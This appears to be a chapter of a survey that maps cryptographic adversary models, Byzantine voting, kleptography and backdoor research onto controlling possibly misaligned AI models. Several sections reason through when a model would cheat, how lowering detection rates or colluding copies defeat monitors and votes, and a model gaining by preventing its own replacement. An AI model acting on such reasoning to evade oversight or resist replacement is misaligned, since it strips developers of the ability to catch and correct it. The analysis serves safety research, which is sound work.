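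Karthikeyan and colleagues define security by comparison with an ideal system that can fetch only entries the recipient may see. An attacker who controls the model's output must be unable to distinguish the real system from the ideal one. The definition assumes nothing about how the model picks its tokens, so the guarantee is the same whether the model leaks information on purpose or by mistake. In effect, they treat the model as malicious, but the agent as a whole is only semi-malicious because the wrapper still runs as written.

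The guarantee covers privacy but not the correctness of the answer. The agents leaked nothing in any of the 914 test scenarios. They completed about 84% of the tasks correctly overall, but got every task wrong in 12 scenarios based on real data thefts. Since privacy doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, these results mainly test whether the wrapper works as designed.

Someone must also attach the right policy to each piece of data beforehand. If a policy is missing, the system stops with an error, but if a policy is too permissive, the wrapper still enforces it. A misaligned model could also give Alice a correctly encrypted but false figure for her own salary. AgentCrypt therefore solves a narrower problem than misalignment, but it needs no evidence about the model's goals.

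### Covert parties

Many companies would cheat if they could get away with it, but being caught would do them too much harm. Aumann and Lindell introduced the covert class for such parties. A covert party may break the protocol in any way, as a malicious party can, and may succeed. The protocol guarantees only that the honest parties will detect an attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor *e*.

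They show how this works with Andrew Yao's well-known two-party protocol. One party builds a "garbled circuit", an encrypted version of the calculation that the other can run without seeing the builder's input. A dishonest builder could supply a circuit that calculates something else, such as the other party's salary. The other party therefore asks for ℓ circuits, picks one at random to use, and makes the builder open the rest for inspection. If one circuit is faulty, the builder escapes detection only if the other party picks that circuit to use, which has a probability of 1/ℓ.

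A builder can also cheat when handing over the keys for the other party's input. To catch this, the protocol splits each input bit into *m* random parts. The overall deterrence factor is:

*e* = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1 − *m*))

With ℓ = *m* = 3, *e* is ½, and with ℓ = *m* = 10, it is about 0.9. Raising *e* to 0.99 takes just over 100 circuits, so making a cheater ten times less likely to escape detection takes about ten times as many circuits. The number of circuits is therefore as poor a substitute for key length as the number of tests. These circuit counts were still low for 2010, when one of the best protocols with malicious security needed a comparable parameter of at least 680.

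Auditing a random sample of a model's actions works similarly, except that reviewers can miss a violation in an action they inspect, whereas an opened circuit is plainly correct or faulty. If reviewers inspect 10% of actions and recognise half of the violations among them, they catch only 5% of all violations.

Some cheating leaves no evidence in any single case. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a party that should send a random bit but always sends 1. An honest party sends 1 half the time, so one message can't show that the party cheated. This is one reason they require the protocol itself to detect cheating in each run, instead of requiring only that cheats and honest parties behave differently on average. A model that steers customers slightly towards one supplier could be just as hard to catch from a single case, since each recommendation could be defensible on its own.

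### When cheating doesn't pay

Whether a given probability of detection deters a cheat depends on what the cheat could win or lose. Let *G* be the gain from cheating undetected and *L* the penalty for being caught. If a caught cheat gains nothing, the expected profit from cheating is (1 − *e*)*G* − *eL*, so cheating fails to pay when:

*eL* > (1 − *e*)*G*

Suppose a bank could make $1 million by secretly learning a rival's input. If the probability of being caught, *e*, is ½, a penalty above $1 million makes cheating unprofitable. The penalty must exceed about $111,000 when *e* = 0.9, and $9 million when *e* = 0.1.

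The strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions guarantees that a cheating party learns nothing if it is caught. Under a weaker one, the cheating party learns the other party's input whether or not it is caught. To deter cheating, the penalty *L* must then satisfy *eL* > *G*, where *e* is the probability of being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating.

| Probability of detection | Penalty needed if a caught cheat gains nothing | Penalty needed if a caught cheat keeps the gain |
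|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × *G* | 100 × *G* |
| 10% | 9 × *G* | 10 × *G* |
| 50% | *G* | 2 × *G* |
| 90% | 0.11 × *G* | 1.11 × *G* |

Whether a check comes before or after an action matters most when detection is likely. An agent that has sent stolen data to an outsider keeps its gain even if the developer notices afterward, because nobody can take the data back. If a monitor stops the message before it leaves, the agent gets nothing. When the chance of detection is 90%, the same penalty therefore deters a gain ten times as large if the check comes before the action rather than after it.

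A rational party cheats at any step where it expects to benefit from doing so. Protocols for rational parties are designed to make following the rules each party's best choice, as long as the others follow them too.

For example, suppose two people each hold half of a secret. Learning it is worth $100 to each of them, or $150 if the other doesn't learn it. In a single simultaneous exchange, each does better by sending nothing. A protocol can fix this by running many rounds in which the halves may be fake, and neither person knows beforehand which round is real. The exchange ends if either withholds a half. If a round has a 50% chance of being real, withholding earns $75 on average, half of $150, while cooperating eventually earns $100.

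This is the same inequality as before, with a gain of $50, a loss of $100 and a 50% chance that cheating backfires. The protocol depends on those values being right. If one person would pay $250 to be the only one who knows, withholding earns $125 on average and the protocol fails. A covert protocol is less fragile because its probability of detection doesn't depend on what the cheat wants.

A model that pursues a goal by weighing the consequences of its actions resembles a rational party. But to design a protocol for such a model, a developer would have to know how much it values each outcome, and anyone who knew that would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

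### What a model has to lose

Companies have reputations, customers and money to lose. *Calling Out Cheaters* strengthens covert security by giving the honest party a certificate that proves cheating to outsiders, such as a judge, and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. The paper argues that fear of public humiliation or legal consequences would make even a small deterrence factor sufficient. Neither threat obviously matters to a model, but a certificate might put pressure on the company that built the model, since that company can be fined.

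Developers can shut a model down, retrain it or take away its permissions. How much the model loses from any of these depends on its goals. A model whose only goal is to finish its current task loses something if the developer interrupts it, but nothing if the developer retrains it afterwards. When that loss, *L*, is zero, the inequality holds only if detection is certain or cheating gains nothing.

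A model with long-term goals may have more to lose, even if it doesn't value its own continuation, because it will stop working towards those goals if retraining gives it different ones. But a model that expects to be replaced soon has less to lose. Suppose a model puts a value of 100 on what it could achieve by staying in place for years, but expects a 90% chance of being replaced first. Behaving well is then worth 10 to it. If successful cheating would prevent the replacement, the model gains 90 by succeeding and loses 10 by being caught, so the developer would need more than a 90% chance of detection to deter it.

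If 100 copies of a model each cheat once at the same moment, and the developer catches each with 90% probability, ten will succeed on average. The developer could then retrain every copy, but this might be too late if the model needed only one success.

During training, *L* has a clear meaning because the developer sets it. Suppose an undetected cheat earns one extra point and a detected one loses four. If the developer detects 25% of cheating, the model loses an average of 0.25 points per attempt, so training should discourage cheating even if the model does not fear punishment.

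However, a model can also raise its score by becoming harder to catch. If the detection rate falls to 10%, cheating earns 0.5 points per attempt on average, and training starts to encourage it. In a covert protocol, *e* is a proven minimum detection rate for every efficient method of cheating, but a developer can only estimate the rate for a model from cheating that the model has tried and the developer knows about.

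### Static and adaptive corruption

Cryptographers also specify when the attacker can corrupt parties. This is largely separate from how those parties behave, so a protocol may face, for example, covert parties corrupted at any time. Nargis and Hasan study this combination in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*.

A static attacker must choose which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an adaptive attacker can choose as it runs. Suppose a system of 1,000 computers picks ten at random to share a secret key, and the attacker can corrupt up to 100 computers. A static attacker has less than a one in 10 billion chance of controlling all ten. An adaptive attacker can wait until the system has picked the ten and then corrupt them all.

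An AI model that is already misaligned when developers deploy it resembles a statically corrupted party. An agent hijacked during a task by a malicious web page is closer to an adaptively corrupted one, especially if the attacker first worked out which agent had access to the payment system. But cryptographic attacker models count each corruption separately, whereas copies of an AI model share the same parameters. A flaw from training therefore affects every copy, and a web page that hijacks one may well hijack the rest.

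### Mobile attackers

A static or adaptive attacker usually keeps the parties it has corrupted, but a mobile attacker moves from one party to another and may eventually corrupt them all. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991) introduced this class in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, with the example of a virus spreading through a network. They showed that computations can survive if only a limited fraction of the machines is infected in any one round, assuming that defenders detect infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones.

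Secrets that must be kept for years are vulnerable to an attacker who moves from one computer to another. Suppose three computers hold the numbers 5, 7 and 8, which add up to a secret, 20. An attacker who breaks into a different computer each week has all three numbers after three weeks.

Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, prevent this by regularly changing the shares without changing the secret. After the first week, the computers might add 4, −6 and 2, which sum to zero, to get 9, 1 and 10. A week later, they might add −3, 8 and −5 to get 6, 9 and 5. The attacker who took one share each week now has 5, 1 and 5, which add up to 11 and reveal nothing about the secret. (A real scheme uses much larger random numbers.)

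This only works if the defenders can take computers back from the attacker. Falk, Noble and Rabin, in *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, assume that rebooting a computer removes the attacker and restores the correct program. The computers must also securely delete their old shares, or an attacker who breaks in later could collect them.

In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov built a file service that runs on several computers and recovers in this way. A timer on each computer regularly starts a small recovery program that the attacker can't alter. The program reboots the computer with clean code from a write-protected disk. The computer then replaces the keys that the attacker may have copied, compares its data with the other computers' data, and fetches correct versions of anything damaged. Each computer does this whether or not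 it seems faulty, because a compromised computer may behave normally until the attacker needs it. Under normal conditions, every computer could recover within two to ten minutes without slowing the service much.

### Why retraining isn't a reboot

If the problem came from outside, such as a web page that hijacked the agent, developers can recover an AI agent in much the same way, by ending the session and starting a new one with the original parameters. They also have to check any notes or files the agent saved, since these might pass the hijacker's instructions to the new session. The recovering computer in Castro and Liskov's work has a similar problem, because its saved data may be corrupted.

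If the model acquired the wrong goals in training, reloading its original parameters restores those goals. Developers could go back to a version saved earlier in training, but they have no proof that its goals were right either, and it will lack some of the abilities they wanted. Starting again with the same data and rewards may well produce the same fault. Castro and Liskov's computers can repair their data by comparing it with correct copies elsewhere, but developers have no model with verified goals to use for comparison.

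Retraining therefore changes a model, but there is no known clean state to restore. Since tests can miss hidden faults, developers could follow the file service's example and retrain on a schedule, even if they haven't noticed a problem. But retraining can also make a good model faulty, and Castro and Liskov had to make sure that recovery never did this to a healthy computer.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each round of retraining fixes a misaligned model with probability *a* and spoils an aligned one with probability *b*. After many rounds, the probability that the model is misaligned settles at:

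*b* / (*a* + *b*)

An ideal reboot has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the result is zero. If retraining fixes 90% of misaligned models and spoils 5% of aligned ones, the result is about 5%. If it fixes only half, the result is about 9%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that a fault is equally likely to survive each round, although some faults may be much harder to remove. If a misaligned model could hide its goals from every round of retraining, *a* would be zero, and further rounds could only spoil aligned models.

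## Voting among models and the problem of shared failures

Castro and Liskov's file service keeps working while an attacker controls some of its computers, because the other computers outvote them. Developers who can't tell whether a model has the right goals could similarly give several models the same task and act only on an answer that enough of them support. This protects the developers only if few of the models fail at the same time.

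### The Byzantine generals

In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described Byzantine generals camped around a city. The generals must all attack or all retreat, and they can communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors, who might tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat. Computer scientists therefore call a fault Byzantine when the faulty component may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different peers.

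Suppose *N* components have to agree on a decision, at most *f* of them are faulty, and a decision takes effect once *q* of them have signed it. A group of *q* signers is called a quorum, and its size has to meet two conditions:

- Faulty components may never reply, and the others can't tell a silent component from a slow one. The honest components must therefore be able to form a quorum without them, so *q* ≤ *N* − *f*.
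- Two quorums must never sign conflicting decisions. Any two groups of *q* components share at least 2*q* − *N* members. A faulty member might sign both decisions, but an honest one signs only one, so the overlap must include at least one honest member. This requires 2*q* − *N* > *f*.

Substituting the largest possible quorum, *N* − *f*, into the second condition gives *N* > 3*f*, so the smallest system that tolerates *f* faults has 3*f* + 1 components and quorums of 2*f* + 1. Tolerating one fault requires four components and quorums of three, since any two quorums share at least two members and only one can be faulty. With three components, a quorum could have only two members, and two quorums might share only the faulty component.

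Fewer components are enough if a trusted program counts the votes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses 2*f* + 1 models, on the grounds that model errors are not malicious. With a trusted counter, the same number would be enough even if *f* of them were malicious, because each model votes once and can't send different votes to different peers. If the honest models all give the same answer, their *f* + 1 votes outnumber the other *f*. But the counting program then becomes part of the honest code that the whole system depends on.

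Secure computation has similar thresholds, which depend on how the corrupted parties behave and whether their computing power is limited:

| Task | Corrupted parties tolerated | Out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agreement, as derived above | Fewer than a third | 2 |
| Secure computation, semi-honest parties, unlimited computing power | Fewer than half | 3 |
| Secure computation, malicious parties, unlimited computing power, no chance of error | Fewer than a third | 2 |
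| The same with a tiny chance of error and a channel that sends everyone the same message | Fewer than half | 3 |
| Secure computation, malicious parties, limited computing power, no promise that everyone gets the result | All but one | 6 |

### AI models as Byzantine components

In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), deVadoss and Artzt propose applying the 3*f* + 1 rule to AI. Several isolated modules receive the same input, and each proposes an action. One module acts as leader and sends its proposal to the rest. The modules then exchange messages about which proposal they received, and commit to a proposal once 2*f* + 1 of them confirm it. If they don't reach agreement under that leader, another module takes over. A supervisor can restart or replace a module that the others repeatedly outvote.

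They claim that no single faulty or deceptive module could then easily steer the system into an unsafe state. They report no experiments, and their main evidence is redundancy in aerospace, such as the Space Shuttle's four synchronised flight computers. Those four ran the same software, so a bug could have affected them all, and engineers added a fifth computer with independently written software as a backup.

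deVadoss and Artzt's proposal has the same weakness. They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if one flaw affects more than *f* modules, and that modules with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They therefore recommend combining voting with alignment work. Misalignment would be this kind of flaw in a group of copies, because every copy would share it.

One of their examples also shows that following the majority can be a mistake. Four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. This is sensible if the lone module is faulty, but if it has the only sensor with a clear view, the majority has outvoted the only module that was right.

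### When honest components are wrong

The quorum proof guarantees that honest components make the same decision. In a file service, that decision is also correct, because every honest computer runs the same correct program. But a model can follow the voting rules and still approve something harmful by mistake.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes several models reviewing a request to let a software account change a live system. Every model authenticates itself, reads the same evidence and votes once. The protocol works as designed and none of the models is a traitor, yet they approve the request, which breaches a boundary meant to isolate the system.

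To allow for such mistakes, they add two numbers to the usual *f*. Let *e* be the largest number of honest models that wrongly approve the same bad action, and *u* the largest number that fail to approve a good one. A bad action can't reach a quorum if *q* > *f* + *e*, and a good one can if *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*. Together with the overlap condition, this requires roughly:

*N* > 2*f* + *e* + *u* and *N* > 3*f* + 2*u*

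Seven models that tolerate two Byzantine faults cannot also tolerate a mistaken refusal (*u* must be zero). If both Byzantine models stay silent and one honest model wrongly rejects a good action, only four votes remain, and a quorum needs five. If the developer allows for only one Byzantine model, a quorum of five still works when one honest model wrongly rejects a good action or three wrongly approve a bad one.

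The developer has to measure *e* and *u* by testing the models together. He and Yu recommend repeating the tests about every 30 days and after any change to a model or its tools. They warn that estimates from typical tasks may not hold if an opponent can choose the tasks. They prove that no rule based only on counting votes can guarantee correct decisions, so the developer needs a further assumption about how errors cluster, or some other evidence that the decision is right.

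### Seven models with a 5% failure rate

Suppose seven models can tolerate two faults, and each model is faulty on 5% of tasks. If the faults are independent, the chance that three or more models are faulty on the same task is:

1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 · 0.05 · 0.95⁶ − 21 · 0.05² · 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.4%

If the seven models are copies that always fail together, the chance of failure is 5%, the same as for one model.

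A rare shared cause of failure can remove most of the benefit of a larger group. Suppose that on 0.5% of tasks something makes every model fail, and the remaining faults are independent. Seven models would then exceed their fault threshold on about 0.8% of tasks. A group of 31 models that tolerates ten faults would exceed its threshold on at least 0.5% of tasks, compared with about one task in six million without the shared cause. He and Yu prove more generally that if a shared cause can make a large enough group of models approve a bad action, adding more copies never brings the risk below the probability of that cause.

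### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers have long tried to avoid shared faults by having separate teams write programs for the same task, a method called N-version programming. A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson challenged the assumption that these programs fail independently, because separately written versions could fail on the same inputs.

This can happen without any contact between the programmers, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one task in ten is hard, and each of seven models fails on half of the hard tasks, independently of the others, and on none of the rest. Each model's overall failure rate is 5%, but at least three models fail on 77% of the hard tasks, or 7.7% of all tasks. The group therefore exceeds its threshold more often than seven identical copies would, since the copies would fail together on only 5% of tasks.

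Exceeding the threshold doesn't always produce a bad decision. A wrong answer reaches a quorum only if five models support it, so scattered errors are less dangerous than matching ones.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer. The study used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards and compared every pair of models on only the questions that both got wrong.

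| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers controlled for whether the models came from the same company and, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, whether they had the same architecture. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

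Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also pick the same ones more often than chance. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the figures, because good models will agree on the correct answer and the leaderboard will count it as a shared mistake. Neither problem affects a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions. Their ratings tended to differ from human ratings in similar ways, although the human ratings are subjective.

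*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 problems out of more than 12,000. If each model had independently failed half of the problems, the chance of all 37 failing a given problem would have been about 1 in 137 billion. On some of the 160 problems, they all gave the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, approached the question with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Accurate models agree often simply because they are right, so the measure compares their agreement with that of two independent models of the same accuracy:

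similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, not only their final choices. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with ten options. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 81% of questions. If they actually agree on 87%, their similarity is about 0.3, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete agreement.

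The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers from other models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a more capable Llama model. A judge that shares a model's misconception will accept the resulting wrong answer.

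Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The models in these studies are now old, so the results don't show how similar current models' mistakes are. If the trend has continued, better models make fewer mistakes, but a vote among them catches a smaller share of the mistakes they still make.

### Collusion and the limit on traitors

Byzantine fault tolerance proofs already cover collusion among up to *f* faulty components, even if they share all their information and coordinate every message. Colluding models can break the guarantee only if there are more than *f* of them, so the developer needs a reason to believe that most of the models won't collude.

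Such a reason is hard to find with copies of one model. Copies with the same wrong goal are all potential traitors, so the number of traitors could be zero or all seven. They may not need to communicate, because identical models that see the same evidence are likely to reach the same conclusion about when to misbehave. Isolation would have stopped OpenAI's agents from exchanging messages in July 2026, but it can't stop this kind of coordination.

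The number of traitors can also grow during a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to others that trust it, until the whole network is compromised. A value of *f* that was right at the start may be too low an hour later.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) simulated collusion among models that score answers. Colluding evaluators gave full marks to answers from malicious models and zero to all others. The system combined the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, because extreme values shift it much less than they shift an average. With eight honest evaluators and six colluders, the system still chose a correct answer, but with a seventh colluder it chose the malicious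 model's answer, even though most evaluators were still honest.

A simplified case with a single score shows how a minority can win. Suppose eight honest evaluators' scores range from 20 to 60 for a bad answer and from 50 to 90 for a good one. Seven colluders give the bad answer 100 and the good one zero. The median of the 15 scores is then 60 for the bad answer, the highest honest score, and 50 for the good one, the lowest. The colluders win because the honest evaluators disagree. In the experiment, the malicious answers were also fairly easy to recognise, since they contained advertisements and altered numbers.

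Jo and Park offer a design and experiments, but no proof that covers agents whose answers vary from run to run.

### Honest answers that vary

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical protocols assume honest components give the same output for the same input, but two honest copies of a language model may not, because they pick tokens at random. The number of correct votes then varies from run to run, so a fixed limit on faults becomes probabilistic. The paper treats generalising the classical bound as an open problem.

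For simple decisions, developers can avoid much of the trouble by having models vote on a short list of actions, such as "approve" or "reject", instead of comparing whole texts. They could also remove the randomness, but then all seven copies would always give the same answer and be no better than one.

Models also have trouble reaching agreement through conversation. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran hundreds of simulations in which agents had to agree on a number but had no reason to prefer any particular number. The agents did not agree reliably even when none was malicious, and larger groups did worse. Most failures came from stalled discussions and timeouts, not from agreement on a corrupted value.

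*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It reports that agents based on language models were more reliable than traditional ones because they can reflect on answers and distinguish between them, and it proposes giving more weight to confident agents. This should help when the mistaken agents are unsure, but it could reduce reliability when most agents confidently share a misconception or when a hostile agent can appear confident.

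Instead of relying on conversation, developers can have ordinary software run the protocol and ask each model only for its vote. That removes the stalled discussions, but the models can still make the same mistakes.

### How much independence diversity buys

deVadoss and Artzt recommend modules with different architectures, training data and hardware, ideally from several suppliers. The leaderboard results give a rough idea of the benefit for language models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company went with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. For otherwise typical models, agreement would therefore fall from about 54% for a pair that shares both to 40% for a pair that shares neither. That is still about three times the level for random choice.

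Different companies' models probably remain similar because developers train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Greater differences may require a voter that isn't a language model, such as a program with fixed rules, or a voter that receives different information, as radar does when fog blocks a camera's view. He and Yu argue that developers should give credit only for a measured fall in the number of models that fail together, not for different labels or suppliers.

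The measurements cover mistakes, and nobody has comparable figures for hostile goals. Diversity among models might help more there, because two misaligned models from different companies could have different goals, and neither would then have an obvious reason to help the other deceive its developer. But if both were trained to finish tasks above all else, they might approve the same breach of the rules without planning to cooperate.

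Developers can get more protection from a diverse set of models by requiring all of them to approve a dangerous action, so that one honest and competent model can block a bad action. If each of seven models independently approves a bad action 5% of the time, all seven will approve it less than once in a billion times. However, if each also rejects a good action 5% of the time, at least one will block about 30% of good actions. Requiring unanimous approval also does not protect against a blind spot that all seven share.

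## Cryptography against its own implementation

Voting among models relies on a program to count the votes correctly, just as a proof of an encryption scheme's security assumes that the program follows the scheme. Some cryptographers have dropped this assumption and studied attackers who write the encryption program themselves. Their results are relevant to trained models, whose developers also depend on a program they can't fully inspect.

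### A compiler that passes on a backdoor

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the binary instructions that a computer runs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained how a compiler can add instructions that appear in nobody's source code. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered its C compiler in two ways:

- When the compiler translates the login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password.
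- When the compiler translates its own source code, it adds both of these alterations to the new compiler.

The C compiler is written in C, so engineers use the old version to build the new one. Thompson had to compile his altered source only once. He could then restore the clean source, and every compiler built from it would still contain the backdoor. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

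In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), the programmer Russ Cox describes getting the original code from Thompson and running it. The code is only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one 12,918, and the altered one stayed that size when Cox rebuilt it from clean source. In the 1970s Thompson had let another group of Unix programmers copy the altered compiler. They became suspicious because a bug in Thompson's code made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

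Cox also describes a defence in which engineers compile the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler. The resulting compiler should behave exactly like the suspect one, because both are translations of the same source. The engineers can then compile that source again with the resulting compiler and with the suspect one, and compare the two outputs bit by bit.

Developers can't check a trained model this way, because two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different parameters even if nothing is wrong. As in Thompson's trick, a fault could also pass from one model to the next through training data or code that the first model writes, even if reviewers see nothing wrong with that material.

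### Kleptography

Buyers of a sealed encryption device can see its inputs and outputs but not the program inside. In *Kleptography*, Young and Yung (1997) developed their idea from a year earlier that a manufacturer could make such a device leak its user's secrets through output that looks normal.

A simplified version of their method works against ElGamal. An honest device picks a fresh random power for each message. The manufacturer chooses a secret number *s* and builds gˢ into the dishonest device, which then works as follows:

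1. For the first message, the device picks a random power *a* and transmits gᵃ, as it should.
2. For the second message, it raises gˢ to the power *a*, scrambles the result into a number *b*, and uses *b* in place of a random power.
3. The manufacturer intercepts gᵃ and raises it to the power *s*. This gives the same result, gᵃˢ, so the manufacturer can calculate *b* and decrypt the second message.

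The saboteur relies on the same Diffie–Hellman assumption that makes ElGamal secure. If it holds, the number *b* looks random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. Even someone who takes the device apart finds only gˢ, which isn't enough to read other customers' messages.

### The saboteur's two goals

In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. The documents revealed efforts to weaken standards and tamper with equipment, but gave no sign that the agencies could break the main ciphers. Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Rogaway responded in 2014 with a formal model of algorithm-substitution attacks, in which a saboteur secretly replaces a sound encryption program with another. *SoK* (Yeh 2025), a survey of the field, treats these attacks as a variation on kleptography.

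The replacement program contains a subversion key that only the saboteur knows. In each of the model's two games, a referee flips a coin to choose either the genuine program or the replacement, then uses it to answer all encryption requests. The player has to tell which program the referee is using.

| Game | Player | What the player knows | What winning means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Saboteur | The subversion key, but not the users' keys | The ciphertexts give the saboteur extra information |
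| Detection | User | The users' keys, but not the subversion key | The user can notice the replacement |

An ideal replacement lets the saboteur win the surveillance game while every efficient user does barely better than guessing in the detection game.

Randomised encryption makes it easy for a subverted implementation to leak the user's key. Many schemes put a random number at the start of each ciphertext, and the subverted implementation can replace that number with the user's key, encrypted under the subversion key so that it looks random.

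Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway found a more general attack that works on any scheme with enough randomness. The replacement encrypts the message normally, then uses the subversion key to calculate one bit from the ciphertext. If this bit matches the next bit of the user's key, the replacement sends the ciphertext. Otherwise, it encrypts again with new random numbers. This takes two attempts on average, and in the simplest version 128 messages reveal a 128-bit key. Every ciphertext is one that the genuine program could have produced. The replacement behaves like a semi-malicious party, which follows the protocol but chooses its own "random" numbers.

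### Removing the program's choices

The saboteur can exploit randomised encryption because each message has many valid ciphertexts and the program chooses among them. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway therefore recommended schemes with unique ciphertexts, in which only one sequence of ciphertexts decrypts to a given sequence of messages under a given key.

Such a scheme can't use randomness. It needs memory instead, because a scheme with neither fails the IND-CPA test. For example, the program can number the messages and feed each number into the encryption, so that identical messages get different ciphertexts. Many modern schemes can work this way.

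The 2014 model also requires the replacement's ciphertexts to decrypt correctly every time, since users would soon notice failures. With unique ciphertexts, a replacement that meets this requirement must produce exactly the same output as the genuine program, so it can't leak anything through the ciphertexts.

A language model can't be restricted to one correct output per prompt, because most prompts have many acceptable answers, and a misaligned model could send information through its choice among them. Developers can remove one source of choice by fixing the random numbers used to pick tokens. Anyone with the model's parameters can then recompute an answer and check that it came from that model. This would catch a saboteur who swapped in another model, but not a model with the wrong goals, because the check compares the model only with itself. Developers have no specification of a model's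 correct answers comparable to the one that users of encryption have for its output.

### A trigger that breaks the 2014 model

*A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering, 2015) showed that requiring every ciphertext to decrypt correctly, a seemingly harmless rule, excluded a powerful kind of sabotage from the attacker model. The paper's replacement program behaves exactly like the genuine one unless the message equals the subversion key, in which case it appends the user's key to the ciphertext.

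If the subversion key is a random 128-bit string, a user who tests a billion messages has about a 3 × 10⁻³⁰ chance of finding it. The saboteur only has to get the user's program to encrypt that string. The trigger could also be something easier to arrange, such as a particular network address.

The 2014 model excludes this attack because the altered ciphertext may fail to decrypt. But a saboteur has no reason to avoid a failure that users will almost certainly never see. If the model allows even a negligible chance of decryption failure, practically no encryption scheme meets its definition of security, not even those with unique ciphertexts.

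Degabriele and colleagues proposed checking the program during use rather than relying on a test beforehand. In their definition, a detector receives the user's key and a record of the messages and ciphertexts. A scheme is secure if the detector is always at least as good at noticing that the program was replaced as the saboteur is at exploiting the replacement.

Schemes with unique ciphertexts meet this definition. A detector can recompute each ciphertext with a trusted copy of the genuine program. Any mismatch shows that someone has replaced the program, and if all the ciphertexts match, the saboteur has received only what the genuine program would have sent.

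The defence requires a trusted copy, and it doesn't cover leaks through timing or power consumption. Unless the detector checks each ciphertext before the program sends it, it may also raise the alarm only after the key has leaked.

Ten years later, Colombo and Vizár (2025), in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, considered a saboteur who also has spyware that sends key material out of the device. Cryptographers already had defences against each attack alone, but Colombo and Vizár proved that no encryption scheme can by itself withstand both.

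The separate defences probably conflict. A standard protection against stolen keys is to use a key too large to smuggle out and have the program pick random parts of it for each message. But those random choices give the replacement program a way to leak information. Colombo and Vizár take the random numbers from an outside source that users can verify, and prove that their construction resists the combined attack.

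### Backdoors that nobody can find in advance

The replacement with a trigger resembles the backdoors that Goldwasser and her co-authors described in 2022, some of which go undetected even in a full inspection of the program. In one of their constructions, the altered classifier checks whether part of its input is a valid digital signature on the rest, and if it is, gives the answer the saboteur wants. A tester would therefore have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor.

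As with encryption, checking each input during use may work where inspecting the classifier beforehand fails. The 2022 paper includes a defence that makes many small random changes to an input and averages the classifier's answers. A trigger that depends on tiny, precise changes to the input is unlikely to survive this. The defence assumes that the honest classifier's answers change only gradually as its input changes.

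The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied checking models during use as a way to think about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. Hilton (2024) explains in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods improve a model's average performance on inputs like those in training but don't give good worst-case guarantees. A deceptive model could therefore do very well in training and still misbehave when it notices that training is over.

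### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the problem into a game about functions that return yes or no. Both sides know which class the functions come from, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker picks an original function from the class and a source of inputs.
2. A referee draws a random input from that source to serve as the trigger.
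3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks an altered function from the same class. This function must disagree with the original on the trigger, but can disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs from the source.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either the original function with a fresh random input, or the altered function with the trigger.
5. The defender decides which of the two it received.

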